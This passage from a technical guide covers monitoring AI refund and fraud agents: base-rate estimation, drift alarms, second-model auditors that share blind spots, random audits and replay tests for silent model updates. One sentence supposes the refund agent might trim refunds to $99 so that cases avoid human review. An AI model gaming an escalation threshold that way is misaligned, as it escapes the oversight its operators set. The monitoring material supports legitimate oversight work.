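However, whether a change is pure concept drift depends on what the company records. The switch to generated photographs may show up as an input shift if the company also records whether each file's metadata lists a camera. Recording new information can therefore help more than adding another test, at least until abusers learn to fake it. Base-rate shifts are easier to monitor. If the company assumes that fraud still looks the same, it can use unlabelled cases to estimate how common fraud has become.

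### Using a second model as auditor

A second language model could audit every decision the same day. Mohammadi's step-checking judge performed well in testing, but its false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%, which matters when errors are rare. If 2% of the refund agent's approvals are wrong and the judge catches them all, it would report an error rate of 2% with no false positives, but 5.5% with a false-positive rate of 3.6%.

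People can correct this by checking every approval the judge flags (at most about 77 a day in this example) and a random sample of those it passes. Suppose they check 50 of the passed approvals a day and find three wrong ones in a month. Three errors in 1,500 checks suggests that the judge misses between two and three a day. With about 127 human reviews a day, the company can estimate the number of errors across all 1,400 approvals.

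Mohammadi tested whether the judge could spot a broken procedure, not how it handles cases that had fooled the agent, so the result also provides little evidence about errors the two models might share. If both accept generated photographs, the judge will approve all 100 of those refunds a day and the two will appear to agree perfectly. Anthropic's shopkeeper and AI "CEO", which ran on the same model, shared blind spots in this way.

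Solozobov considers disagreement between models one of the more promising signals of concept drift, but warns that it fails when a change affects all the models in the same way. A model from another supplier may have different weaknesses, although it could have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Giving the auditor evidence that the agent didn't have, such as the courier's records or a search for earlier copies of the photograph, is more useful. The company can then measure shared errors directly by testing the second model on wrong refunds that people found in random audits and counting how many it would have approved. With 28 wrong refunds and 100 random audits a day, staff would find about 60 wrong refunds in a month.

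The auditor can drift too, as Li's grader did when a newer version replaced it. A more lenient auditor would make the refund agent appear to improve. The company can detect this by having the auditor regularly re-examine a fixed set of cases that people have already judged.

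## When fraud or refund abuse becomes more or less common

When thieves make more payments of a familiar kind, the fraud agent flags more payments the same day, and the company can use the number of flags to estimate how much fraud there is. The estimate depends on the agent's recall and false-positive rate, so a change in either can look like a change in fraud.

### Flags and losses at three base rates

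Suppose the fraud agent's recall stays at 80% and its false-positive rate at 1% while fraud becomes rarer or more common. On 100,000 payments a day, the results are:

| Base rate | Frauds | Flags | Precision | Honest customers flagged | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | 1,040 | 4% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 1,158 | 14% | 998 | 40 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,790 | 45% | 990 | 200 |

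When the base rate of fraud rises from 0.2% to 1%, missed frauds rise fivefold, and at $100 each their daily cost goes from $4,000 to $20,000. Flags rise by only 55%, because about 1,000 of them a day fall on honest customers at either rate. Total mistakes, including both missed frauds and wrongful flags, rise by just 15%.

Precision more than triples here as losses grow, just as it improved when fraud doubled in the earlier example. If the fraud rate then falls to 0.05%, precision drops to 4%, and someone may have the agent retrained even though it is working exactly as before.

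The flag rate tracks abuse much better where abuse is common, as it seems to be in retail returns. NRF and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), a survey by the main US retail trade group and a company that handles returns, reports that retailers that track fraudulent returns put them at 9% of all returns. If that share doubled to 18%, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the flag rate would rise from 8.1% to 15.2%. Precision would show little of the change, rising only from 89% to 95%.

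### Estimating the new base rate

Every flag falls on either a fraudulent or an honest payment, so

flag rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If an agent flags 80% of frauds and 1% of legitimate requests, then 1,790 flags in a day of 100,000 requests imply a fraud rate of (1.79% − 1%)/(80% − 1%), or 1%. Each additional 100 flags a day imply about 127 more frauds. A 9% increase in flags, which a busy team might ignore, therefore implies about 20% more fraud.

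In machine learning, a base-rate shift is usually called label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the formula to any number of classes, with one equation for each. Their example is a model that reads chest X-rays. It normally finds pneumonia in 0.1% of patients, and one week in January it finds it in 5%. To work out the true rate from that figure, they need three conditions:

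- Patients with pneumonia, and patients without it, look the same on X-rays as before.
- Every outcome in the new data also occurred in the old data.
- The model's outputs differ enough between outcomes. With two outcomes, this means that recall and the false-positive rate are not equal.

The formula allows for the model's measured error rates, so the model doesn't have to be accurate, but a weak model gives a noisy estimate. If the fraud agent had a recall of only 5%, the divisor would be 4% instead of 79%, and ordinary daily variation in flags would move the estimated base rate by about 0.8 percentage points, four times the rate itself. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966.

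If the model gives probabilities, the company can use those instead of counting flags, with a method Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described in 2002. The company guesses a base rate, corrects every probability for it and averages the results. That average becomes the next guess, and the company repeats the steps until the guess stops changing.

#### How precise the estimate is

On a normal day, chance alone can shift the fraud agent's estimated base rate by about 0.08 percentage points either way, so a true rate of 0.2% could appear as anything from 0.12% to 0.28%. Averaging over a week reduces this uncertainty to about 0.03 points.

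Averaging does not help if the assumed false-positive rate is wrong. If the true rate is 1.1% and the company uses 1%, the formula gives a base rate of about 0.33% every day instead of 0.2%. The random releases from the previous section, about 347 flagged payments a month, measure the false-positive rate to within about 0.04 percentage points. That error alone leaves the base rate uncertain by about 0.05 points, or a quarter of its usual value. The estimate can therefore reveal a fivefold rise in fraud on the first day, but it is too imprecise to determine whether fraud has risen by a tenth.

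Recall matters less at normal levels of fraud. If the agent actually catches 70% of frauds rather than 80%, the estimated fraud rate is 0.17% instead of 0.2%.

### When the flags rise for another reason

Now suppose that fraud stays at 0.2% but an update raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.63%. The agent flags 1,787 payments a day, too close to 1,790 to tell the two cases apart. The formula again gives a base rate of 1%, which is now wrong because the actual rate is still 0.2%.

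| | Normal day | Fraud rises fivefold | False-positive rate rises to 1.63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,158 | 1,790 | 1,787 |
| Honest customers flagged | 998 | 990 | 1,627 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| Precision | 14% | 45% | 9% |

The company should block more payments if fraud has risen. If the agent has instead become worse at recognising honest customers, the company should block fewer payments or go back to the agent's previous version.

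Asking customers is the quickest way to find out whether fraud or the false-positive rate has risen. If staff contact 50 randomly chosen customers whose payments the agent flagged that day, they should find about 22 frauds if fraud has risen and four or five if the false-positive rate has. Appeals also differ between the two cases. If one in ten wrongly blocked customers appeals, the company gets about 99 such appeals a day when fraud rises, the same as usual, and 163 when the false-positive rate rises.

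Chargebacks take longer but need no extra work. By the time 5% of a week's chargebacks have arrived, the company would have about 70 if fraud had risen fivefold and 14 if it hadn't.

The company can check whether only the base rate has changed, without labels from the new period, by applying the formula to each of the agent's risk levels separately. Suppose that 60% of frauds normally get level 5 and 20% get level 4, while 0.1% of honest payments get level 5 and 0.9% get level 4. If only the base rate has changed, the formula gives the same base rate for both levels, 1% in this example. If instead false positives have risen by 63% at both levels, it gives 0.3% for level 5 and 3.2% for level 4. Because these figures differ, something other than the base rate must have changed. The check fails if the newly flagged honest payments are spread across the levels in the same way as frauds.

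When recall falls, the formula underestimates fraud. Suppose that fraud rises to 1,000 cases a day but the agent catches only a fifth of the 800 new ones, perhaps because thieves have learned to avoid it. Flags rise to 1,310 a day, and the formula gives a base rate of 0.39%. From that estimate, the company believes the agent is missing about 80 frauds a day when it is missing 680.

#### Monitoring recall and the false-positive rate directly

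Once labels are available, the company can avoid much of this ambiguity by monitoring the false-positive and false-negative rates rather than measures that depend on the base rate. Prati and de Faria (2026) tested this approach in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. In one simulation, a classifier correctly classified about 85% of both positive and negative cases. When the share of positives fell from 50% to 5%, the F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.36, although recall and the false-positive rate hardly changed.

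Alarms on the overall error rate can give false alarms for the same reason. In simulations where Prati and de Faria changed only the base rate, DDM's probability of a false alarm rose by up to 70 percentage points for a classifier with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate. Alarms on recall and the false-positive rate showed no such increase, either in the simulations or when they resampled four real data sets to change only the base rate.

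They also found that averaging recall over a number of days can overstate current recall after fraud becomes less common. Suppose the fraud agent catches 80% of frauds during a 20-day surge of 1,000 frauds a day, then only 60% during the next 20 days, when there are 200 a day. Its recall over all 40 days is 77%, because five-sixths of the frauds happened during the surge. They solve this by averaging over a set number of frauds instead of days. Averaging over the latest 2,000 frauds would give the correct figure of 60%.

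The method needs many labelled fraud cases. In short simulated streams, it detected a 20-point fall in recall 85% of the time with about 250 positive cases after the change, but only 19% of the time with about 25. It also worked poorly when the data contained other kinds of drift. With electricity-market and airline records in their original order, alarms went off in 68–99% of runs without any deliberate change. Prati and de Faria attribute much of this to real changes in what each class looked like.

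### Correcting scores for the new base rate

After a base-rate shift, a model's scores still reflect how common fraud used to be. The correction works on odds, meaning the probability of fraud divided by the probability that the payment is honest:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, and *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits it to Saerens and colleagues. When the base rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, its odds rise from 0.0020 to 0.0101, a ratio of about 5. A payment with a score of 3% has odds of 0.031. Multiplying by that ratio gives odds of 0.156, or a probability of about 13%. Low scores rise almost fivefold, while a score of 50% rises to 83%.

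The same calculation works for risk levels if the company first turns each level into a probability. In the earlier example, the agent normally gives level 4 to 40 frauds and 898 honest payments a day, so a level 4 payment has a 4.3% chance of being fraudulent. After the fivefold rise in fraud, that chance is 18%.

*Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) cautions that the class proportions in a model's training data may differ from the base rate implied by its scores. This matters for fraud models because companies often add extra fraud cases to the training data. Suppose the scores reflect a base rate of 5%, and nobody has adjusted them. The correct multiplier for a true rate of 1% is then 0.19, and a score of 3% should fall to 0.6% rather than rise to 13%. The company can check which base rate the scores reflect by comparing the average score with the confirmed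 fraud rate over a past period.

The correction also carries over any error in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the error stays the same size in log odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. If the payment with a score of 3% actually had a 2% chance of being fraudulent, its correct new probability would be 9%, not 13%, so the error would grow from one percentage point to four.

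### Cut-offs based on costs and on flag rates

Suppose a missed fraud costs $100 and a wrongful block costs $4 in lost business. The company should block a payment when the expected cost of letting it through is higher than that of blocking it, which happens when the probability of fraud exceeds

cut-off = 4/(4 + 100) = 3.8%

The base rate does not appear in this formula. A rise in fraud makes each payment more likely to be fraudulent but doesn't change what a mistake costs, so the cut-off stays at 3.8% as long as the scores are correct. The payment that used to score 3% was below the cut-off, but its corrected score of 13% is well above it. If the company can't correct the scores, it can make the same decisions by lowering the cut-off on the old scores to about 0.8%.

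The correction matters just as much when fraud falls. At a base rate of 0.05%, a level 4 payment has a 1.1% chance of being fraudulent, so the agent should let it through. Each day, that would allow ten more frauds, costing $1,000, but it would also spare about 900 honest customers, saving $3,600 before those fraud losses.

Many companies instead adjust the cut-off to keep the number of flags constant, often because they have only enough staff to review that many. Suppose the company holds flags at 1,158 a day when fraud rises fivefold. The agent flags all 699 level 5 payments and can flag only 459 of the 1,091 at level 4. If it picks those at random, it misses 316 frauds a day, compared with 200 if the company had not changed the cut-off. The flag rate stays the same, and precision rises to 59%.

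The company also can't see a fall in fraud under this policy. At a base rate of 0.05%, it has to loosen the cut-off to flag another 118 payments, nearly all of them legitimate.

A company with limited staff can still detect these changes by setting its tolerance band on the cut-off. If the company needs a much stricter cut-off than last month to keep flags at 1,158, either fraud or the false-positive rate has probably risen. The company can then hire reviewers, or have the agent ask customers to confirm the payments that staff don't have time to check.

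### Holiday returns and the pandemic

The most predictable surge in refund requests comes after Christmas. Retail TouchPoints' *What the 2025 Holiday Return Season Revealed about Retail’s Fraud Problem* (2026) reports, citing Adobe Analytics, that US returns in November and December 2025 were 1.2% lower than a year earlier. They then rose 4.7% in the days after Christmas, with volumes spiking 25–35% before the new year.

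A spike of that size would bring the refund agent 2,500 to 2,700 requests a day. At its usual approval rate, it would approve 1,750 to 1,890 refunds worth $70,000 to $75,600, so the busiest days would exceed the $75,000 limit. An alarm band on the number of approvals would trigger falsely every day, but a band on the approval rate should not trigger if the mix of requests is the same. If most of the extra requests are legitimate, abuse makes up a smaller share of requests, so the precision of any abuse flag falls even though the agent hasn't changed.

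The holiday surge in returns has more to do with timing and volume than with customers returning a much larger share of what they buy. Retail TouchPoints' *NRF Forecasts Nearly $850 Billion in Returns in 2025* (2025) reports that retailers expected customers to return 17% of holiday purchases, compared with 15.8% for the whole year.

The pandemic caused a much larger change, and it lasted. According to NRF and Happy Returns, US customers returned 8.1% of sales in 2019, 10.6% in 2020 and 16.6% in 2021, and still returned 15.8% in 2025. Many retailers contributed to the rise by competing for online shoppers with free return shipping, longer deadlines and instant refunds.

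If a retailer with steady sales had paid $56,000 a day in refunds in 2019, the same rates would have meant about $73,000 a day in 2020 and $115,000 in 2021. A daily limit of $75,000 would have been just high enough in 2020 but would have held up legitimate refunds every day in 2021. Excluding 2020 from the baseline as an abnormal year would have made the problem worse, because returns never went back to their earlier level. These figures cover all returns, so we can't tell from them whether abuse's share rose or fell.

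### Refund claims with generated photographs

There is now plenty of evidence that customers use AI-generated pictures to claim refunds, but there are few reliable figures on how common this is. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (Xiao, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes the clearest case, in which a court in Hunan, China, convicted a man of fraud. He generated pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, claimed refunds on more than 100 orders and resold the fruit, which was worth over 16,000 yuan (about $2,300).

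His claims averaged roughly $23, so a limit of $100 per refund would not have stopped any of them. A limit of $200 per customer in 30 days would have stopped him after eight refunds, if the seller could tell that they all went to one person. A lawyer quoted by Xiao warns that people whose accounts a platform closes may open new ones. She also says that platforms often compress uploaded pictures and lose the original file information, which would prevent a seller from checking whether the metadata lists a camera.

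A wave of such claims could move the refund agent's approval rate either way. Suppose it receives 100 additional false claims a day:

| False claims approved | Approval rate | Added loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.4% | $4,000 |
| 70 | 70.0% | $2,800 |
| 20 | 67.6% | $800 |

All three rates are inside the band of three standard errors, about 67% to 73%. In the middle row the rate doesn't change, because the agent approves false claims as often as it approves other requests. If abuse grew further and the agent refused most of it, the approval rate would eventually fall below the band. Staff might then conclude that the agent had become too strict and loosen it while abuse was rising.

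British insurers report larger numbers, but they count only the fraud they detect. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* says that the insurer found £86.8 million of fraudulent motor, home and travel claims in 2025, up 71% from £50.9 million in 2024. Its examples include a designer watch made to look damaged with an AI filter. Admiral attributes the rise to both more exaggeration and better detection, but doesn't say how much each contributed. If it had caught 50% of fraud by value in 2024 and 65% in 2025, actual fraud would have risen by about 31%. If detection had instead risen from 50% to 85%, actual fraud would have barely changed, and an alarm on detected fraud would have wrongly signalled an increase.

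Admiral also sees false claims for televisions increase around major sports tournaments and claims for phones increase when a new iPhone comes out. A band on total claims might miss these short surges in one category, so a company can plan narrower checks for known dates. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* reports a similar trend at another insurer, Aviva, where the value of detected motor fraud rose by 39% and more claims came with generated images.

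Among retailers, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Digiday describes an online seller who noticed that the tear in a customer's photograph didn't look like frayed cotton. One of the images had an AI watermark, and a review of recent tickets found a handful of others that looked generated. Howland (2026), in *NRF finds shoplifting stabilizing as online fraud grows*, describes a survey of loss-prevention specialists at more than 60 large retailers, whose main concerns included phone and gift-card scams. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* reports that returns abuse grew 15% in six months, but the figure comes from Forter, which sells fraud prevention.

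In April 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of dangerous products, published its *Request for Information Regarding Consumer Product Recall Fraud* (2026). It asks companies whether they have seen artificially generated images in refund claims for recalled products. About 60% of the recalls the commission approved in 2025 offered a full or partial refund. The commission is concerned that false claims may distort its data on how many dangerous products have left people's homes. A recall could then meet its threshold for success while too many products were still in use, because each false claim would look like one more product removed.

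### When someone else has to pay for fraud

A change in who bears the losses can make a cut-off wrong even if fraud stays the same. In October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks and payment companies to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half.

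Suppose the average fraud is £100, a wrongful block costs £4, and the sender's bank used to refund a quarter of its customers' losses voluntarily. A missed fraud cost the bank £25, so its best cut-off was 4/29, or 14%. Under the new rule, a missed fraud costs it £50, so the best cut-off is 4/54, or 7%. A bank that kept its old cut-off would let through too many suspicious transfers. The change is greater for the recipient's bank, which may have paid nothing before and so had little financial reason to stop the money.

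Lowering the cut-off increases the number of flags, so a drift alarm on the flag rate would go off even though customers and thieves were behaving as before. Reported fraud may rise too, because victims who expect a refund have more reason to report it. The bank therefore needs a new baseline for both measures from the date the rule takes effect.

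## When the inputs, the abusers or the agent itself change

A bank knows when a new reimbursement rule takes effect, so it can start a new baseline that day. It usually won't know when other changes begin, such as customers' habits drifting, abusers learning the limits, or a supplier updating the agent's model without notice.

### Slow drift

Suppose the refund agent's approval rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, perhaps because customers learn which explanations work. After 100 days, it has gone from 70% to 80%. If none of the extra refunds were deserved, they have cost about $404,000 in total, yet the agent is still paying out $64,000 a day, below its $75,000 limit.

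A rolling baseline follows the drift. If it averages the previous 30 days, its data are 15.5 days old on average, so at 0.1 points a day it lags by about 1.6 points. The band extends 3.1 points either side, so a typical day stays inside it however far approvals climb. About every two weeks, a day crosses the upper limit by chance, but the next day is usually back inside, so the alarm looks like a one-off. With the wider band for a daily spread of 2.5 points, there would be only about one alarm in the 100 days.

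Prati and de Faria derive the same result for averages that gradually give old data less weight. Under steady drift, the lag settles at the speed of the drift multiplied by the average age of the data. With a 30-day window, the typical day stays inside the band if the drift is slower than about 0.2 points a day.

A frozen baseline stays at 70%. The average day passes the baseline's upper limit on day 31, but the first alarm typically comes around day 19, when an unusually high day crosses the limit. By then the extra refunds have cost about $15,000. With the wider band, the first alarm comes around day 37, at a cost of about $56,000.

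The drawback is that a frozen baseline reacts to legitimate change as well. If the retailer extends its returns deadline and approvals settle at 74%, about four days in five will be above the limit until someone changes the baseline. The rolling baseline adjusts within about three weeks. The company can run both and compare them:

| Rolling baseline | Frozen baseline | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
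| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change |
| Quiet | Alarm | Slow drift, or an old change that nobody has dealt with |
| Alarm | Quiet | A sudden return to normal after slow drift |

It can also limit how far the rolling baseline may move from the frozen one, for example to two points unless someone approves more. In this example, someone would have to decide after about five weeks whether to allow further movement.

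The company should replace the frozen baseline only when it knows what changed and an audit shows that the agent's error rate is still acceptable. Resetting it just to stop the alarms lets drift accumulate in small steps. Three resets of three points each would raise the "normal" approval rate from 70% to 79%. Keeping the original baseline on the same chart shows the total drift.

### Thresholds set on shuffled history

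Companies usually test an alarm threshold on past data, and the order of those data matters. Prati and de Faria set thresholds on shuffled copies of electricity-market and airline records, where only 5% of runs gave a false alarm. On the records in their original order, the same thresholds gave false alarms in 68–99% of runs. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order eliminated the false alarms, but the alarms then lost almost all ability to detect faults that the researchers created by scrambling the values of the model's most important inputs.

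Shuffling the days removes the tendency of one bad day to follow another. Suppose the company watches a seven-day average of the approval rate, and each day's deviation from normal is correlated with the previous day's at 0.6. The weekly average then varies about 1.7 times as much as it would in shuffled data. Limits set on the shuffled data to give a false alarm in one week out of 370 will actually give one in about one week out of 12. Shuffling individual requests across days is worse, because it also removes most of the variation between days.

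Data in their original order pose a different problem because they contain real drift. If the threshold is high enough that none of the changes in the past two years would trigger an alarm, a new fault of the same size won't trigger one either.

Prati and de Faria tried to separate the two effects by allowing for the correlation while keeping the threshold from the shuffled data:

| | Electricity | Airlines |
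|---|---|---|
| False alarms without the allowance | 99% | 73–78% |
| False alarms with it | 22–25% | 45–51% |
| Alarms after the fault without the allowance | 91–97% | 91–95% |
| Alarms after the fault with it | 9–29% | 60–81% |

The high detection rates without the allowance mean little, because a monitor that nearly always raises an alarm will also raise one after a fault. Correlation explains some of the false alarms, and real drift probably explains the rest. The allowance also needs a long record. Estimating it from only the first 600 cases of each stream still left false alarms at 56–74%.

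A company can reduce false alarms by first adjusting for known causes of variation, such as weekends and changes in the mix of requests, and then testing the threshold on past data in its original order. It should also add faults of known size to that data and count how many the alarm catches. If the smallest fault the alarm can detect would still cost the company too much, lowering the threshold will only bring back the false alarms, and the money is better spent on audits.

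### Abusers who learn the limits

Abusers change their behaviour in response to the controls. If refunds of up to $100 go through automatically and larger ones go to a person, claims tend to cluster just under $100. Abusers may also file repeat claims soon after a 30-day limit resets, or use several accounts that share an address and keep each within its own allowance.

To detect claims gathering just below the limit, the company can compare their number with the number just above it. Suppose the limit is $100 and a normal week brings 280 requests between $90 and $100 and 224 between $100 and $110, so 56% are below the limit. If the lower group grows to 420 while the upper one stays the same, 65% are below it. A change that large would happen by chance far less than once in 1,000 weeks.

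Some refunds gather just under $100 because many products cost $99.99, so the company should compare the counts with the same price ranges in the baseline rather than expect a smooth curve. The agent may also cause the gathering if it trims refunds to $99 to avoid handing over the case. Charting the amounts customers request separately from the amounts the agent pays will show whether the pattern comes from the customers or the agent.

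#### Secret and random limits

Keeping a limit secret makes it harder to exploit, but only for a while. Anyone who can make repeated claims can learn roughly where a fixed limit is by seeing which ones are approved immediately, and abusers share what they learn. Secrecy also means that honest customers can't tell why one claim took a minute and another took a week, and staff can't explain it to them.

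Random checks stay effective longer because abusers have no fixed rule to learn. Suppose the company sends a random 10% of refunds between $50 and $100 to a person before paying. Someone who makes 20 false claims in that range has an 88% chance of facing at least one check. If 300 refunds a day fall in that range, the person checks about 30 of them. At $5 per check, that costs $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year.

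The random audits described earlier already help with this. If the company audits 100 of 1,400 approvals a day, there is a 77% chance that it audits at least one of the same 20 claims. If auditors recognise only half of false claims, the chance that they catch at least one is 52%. These audits come after the payment, so they deter abuse only if the company acts on the results, for example by sending that customer's later claims to a person.

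The main objection to randomness is that it treats identical claims differently. That is easier to defend when the company randomly selects claims only for review, not for refunds. The company can state publicly that it may review any claim. The outer limits, such as $75,000 a day, should stay fixed because the company's maximum loss depends on them.

### Triggers based on internal confidence

Aldridge and Krawciw suggest monitoring signals inside the model, which abusers can't directly observe, instead of the model's stated confidence. One such signal is how far a payment's embedding lies from those of normal payments. The company would measure the confidence indicated by these signals over a trusted period, then send a payment to a person whenever that confidence fell a set number of standard deviations below the average. The payment would wait for that person's decision, because declining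 it automatically would harm honest customers and approving it automatically would make the check pointless.

If the signal followed a normal curve, a trigger at three standard deviations would hold about 135 of the fraud agent's 100,000 daily payments, and a trigger at two would hold almost 2,300. Because fraud rings adapt within days or weeks, Aldridge and Krawciw recommend resetting the trigger often. Frequent resets have the same weakness as a rolling baseline, so they also call for an audit whenever the trigger has moved materially since the last reset.

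They have not tested the proposal, and evidence on whether internal confidence reveals mistakes is mixed. Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, found that a signal calculated from the model's scores for its possible answers predicted whether the answer was right. When the models could decline to answer, they withheld low-confidence answers, and accuracy on the rest rose almost to its maximum. But in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a measure based on Gemma 3 27B's internal activity ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

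Models can also be consistently wrong. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three small models answered financial questions, and the researchers called an answer confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. On one set of questions, 19% of Qwen3-8B's answers were confident and wrong, which was nearly two-thirds of all its mistakes. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 5%, or about one mistake in eight. (Agreement between repeated answers is a different measure from the internal signal, which might do better.)

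Keeping the signal secret also hides less than it seems to, because fraudsters can still see that a payment is waiting and learn from that which payments to avoid. Fraudsters who imitate ordinary payments well may never trigger the signal.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that most deployed models don't reveal the probabilities behind their words, so many companies couldn't use the method. A company that does have access could start by auditing equal numbers of low-confidence and ordinary decisions. If the error rates are similar, the trigger only adds delay. Even if they differ, an agent can still be confident and wrong, as Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge, so they also want a hard limit on what it may do without a person's approval.

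### When the agent's decisions change the cases

The agent also influences which cases it will see next. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) defines performative drift as drift that occurs when a model's predictions affect the data it later predicts. Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish it from drift that would have happened anyway.

Suppose each false claim that the refund agent pays leads to 1.2 more the following month, because the customer tries again or tells others. If the agent pays 70% of false claims, their number is multiplied by 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 each month, and 100 claims a month fall to about 12 after a year. If an update raises the share it pays to 90%, the multiplier becomes 1.08 and 100 claims a month grow to about 250. Wrong refunds rise by less than a third at first, but false claims now increase every month instead of falling. A few months later,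 it would look as if customers had become less honest, even though the update caused the increase.

The company can measure this effect by giving an update to a random half of its customers first. If those customers make more claims in the following months than the other half, the update is attracting the extra claims. The comparison doesn't capture word of mouth between the two halves, so it may understate the effect.

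A fraud agent's precision can also fall because the agent is deterring thieves. Suppose the agent improves and catches 95% of frauds, and thieves respond by moving elsewhere, so that attempts fall from 200 a day to 50. The agent now flags about 1,000 honest customers a day to stop 48 frauds, and its precision falls from 14% to under 5%. Someone might reasonably decide that the agent no longer justifies the false alarms and loosen it, which would bring the thieves back. Data on current cases can't show how many thieves the agent keeps away, so it is safer to loosen it in small steps and wait for the chargebacks from each step before taking the next.

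The agent's decisions also determine which cases get labels, so without the random releases described earlier, each retrained model or rewritten set of rules inherits the previous version's blind spots.

### When the agent changes

A company can change its own agent by editing the instructions or replacing a tool, but its supplier can also change the agent without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. For six of the providers, it reports between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year.

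Chauvin and colleagues' test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities fluctuate, so the test compares their averages over several requests at two different times. It can detect changes as small as a single step of extra training, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large gateway return the probabilities. The test also reacts to new hardware or software, and it doesn't show whether the agent's decisions have changed.

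#### Replaying stored cases

To find out whether decisions have changed, the company can give the agent the same cases every night. It stores, say, 500 past requests with everything the tools returned at the time. The agent decides them again using those recorded responses, and a program compares the new decisions with the old ones without paying anyone. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay. Customers can't affect the result, because the cases are always the same:

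| Live approval rate | Replayed decisions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | Unchanged | The requests or the tools changed |
| Moved | Moved | The agent changed, and perhaps the requests too |
| Unchanged | Moved | The agent changed, but another change hides it |

Several details can spoil the comparison. If the agent makes a call during the replay that it didn't make originally, there will be no recorded answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends an explicit rule for such calls. The replay also has to use the original date, or the agent will refuse every old request for missing the returns deadline. If the live agent keeps notes or updates its own rules, the replay needs the current versions.

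Recorded responses also hide changes in the tools. If the eligibility check starts to approve items it used to reject, the replay will still look normal. The company can test for this by sending the stored queries to the live tools, limited to those that only look things up, and comparing the new answers with the recorded ones. *Chronicle* (2026) generalises the idea by letting a developer run one changed component while taking everything else from the record.

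*RADE* (2026) uses the simplest score for a replay, the share of requests that get a different outcome. Someone should read those requests to see whether the change is a fault, since the new decision may be better. The score misses changes within an outcome, such as a refund of $60 instead of $40, so the company should also compare amounts.

#### Normal variation between runs

An unchanged agent can handle the same case differently from one run to the next. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 94–95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls with the same inputs and results. An alarm on any change in that sequence would therefore go off often, even when the agent hasn't changed.

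An agent's scores also vary between identical runs. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran one financial research agent seven times without changing anything, and it met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria. An automatic tuning program accepted one change because the agent then met seven more criteria, but two of the identical runs also differed by seven. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the questions used for tuning but by only 1.5 points on nine new questions, well within the normal variation. The researchers had written down in advance what would count as an improvement, so they couldn't adjust the rule to suit the result.

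The company can measure this variation by replaying the unchanged agent for a few weeks. Suppose it finds that 450 of the 500 stored cases always get the same decision and the other 50 are borderline, equally likely to go either way. If the program compares each run with one earlier run, about 25 decisions will differ on a normal night, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. An alarm at 36 changed decisions is then about three standard deviations above normal.

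The number of approvals among the 500 cases also has a standard deviation of 3.5, or 0.7 percentage points. The live approval rate varies by 2.5 points because it also depends on the day's requests. If an update makes the agent approve an additional 3% of all requests, the replay has about a 90% chance of detecting the change on the first night, while the band on the live rate would take about four weeks to detect it.

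A single replay is less reliable for individual cases. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of a small Llama model the same 2,000 questions ten times each, and compared the results with a single run of each version. The single runs missed 42% of the questions on which the model had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they showed were noise. Three runs per question would have been enough for good reliability. The company can therefore run all 500 cases once a night and repeat only those whose decision has changed.

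A test of how consistently an agent decides the same case should use the same number of runs each time, because more runs make full agreement less likely. In Khatchadourian's example, an agent gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs of this agent all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time.

#### How much model versions differ

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that a new version can change many individual answers while the average barely changes. In Cacioli's test, the newer Llama model's accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points higher, but its answers had reliably improved on 11% of questions and become worse on 10%. Its answers became worse mainly in physics, while a newer Qwen model's became worse in law. A refund agent could similarly improve on late parcels and become worse on damaged goods, so the company should examine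 replay results for each type of request.

Models that grade other work show similar changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on student essays and found that strictness changed in every pair. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer models on scoring research proposals and found that the newer ones weren't consistently stricter or more lenient.

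| Update | Change in the average | Change in individual cases |
|---|---|---|
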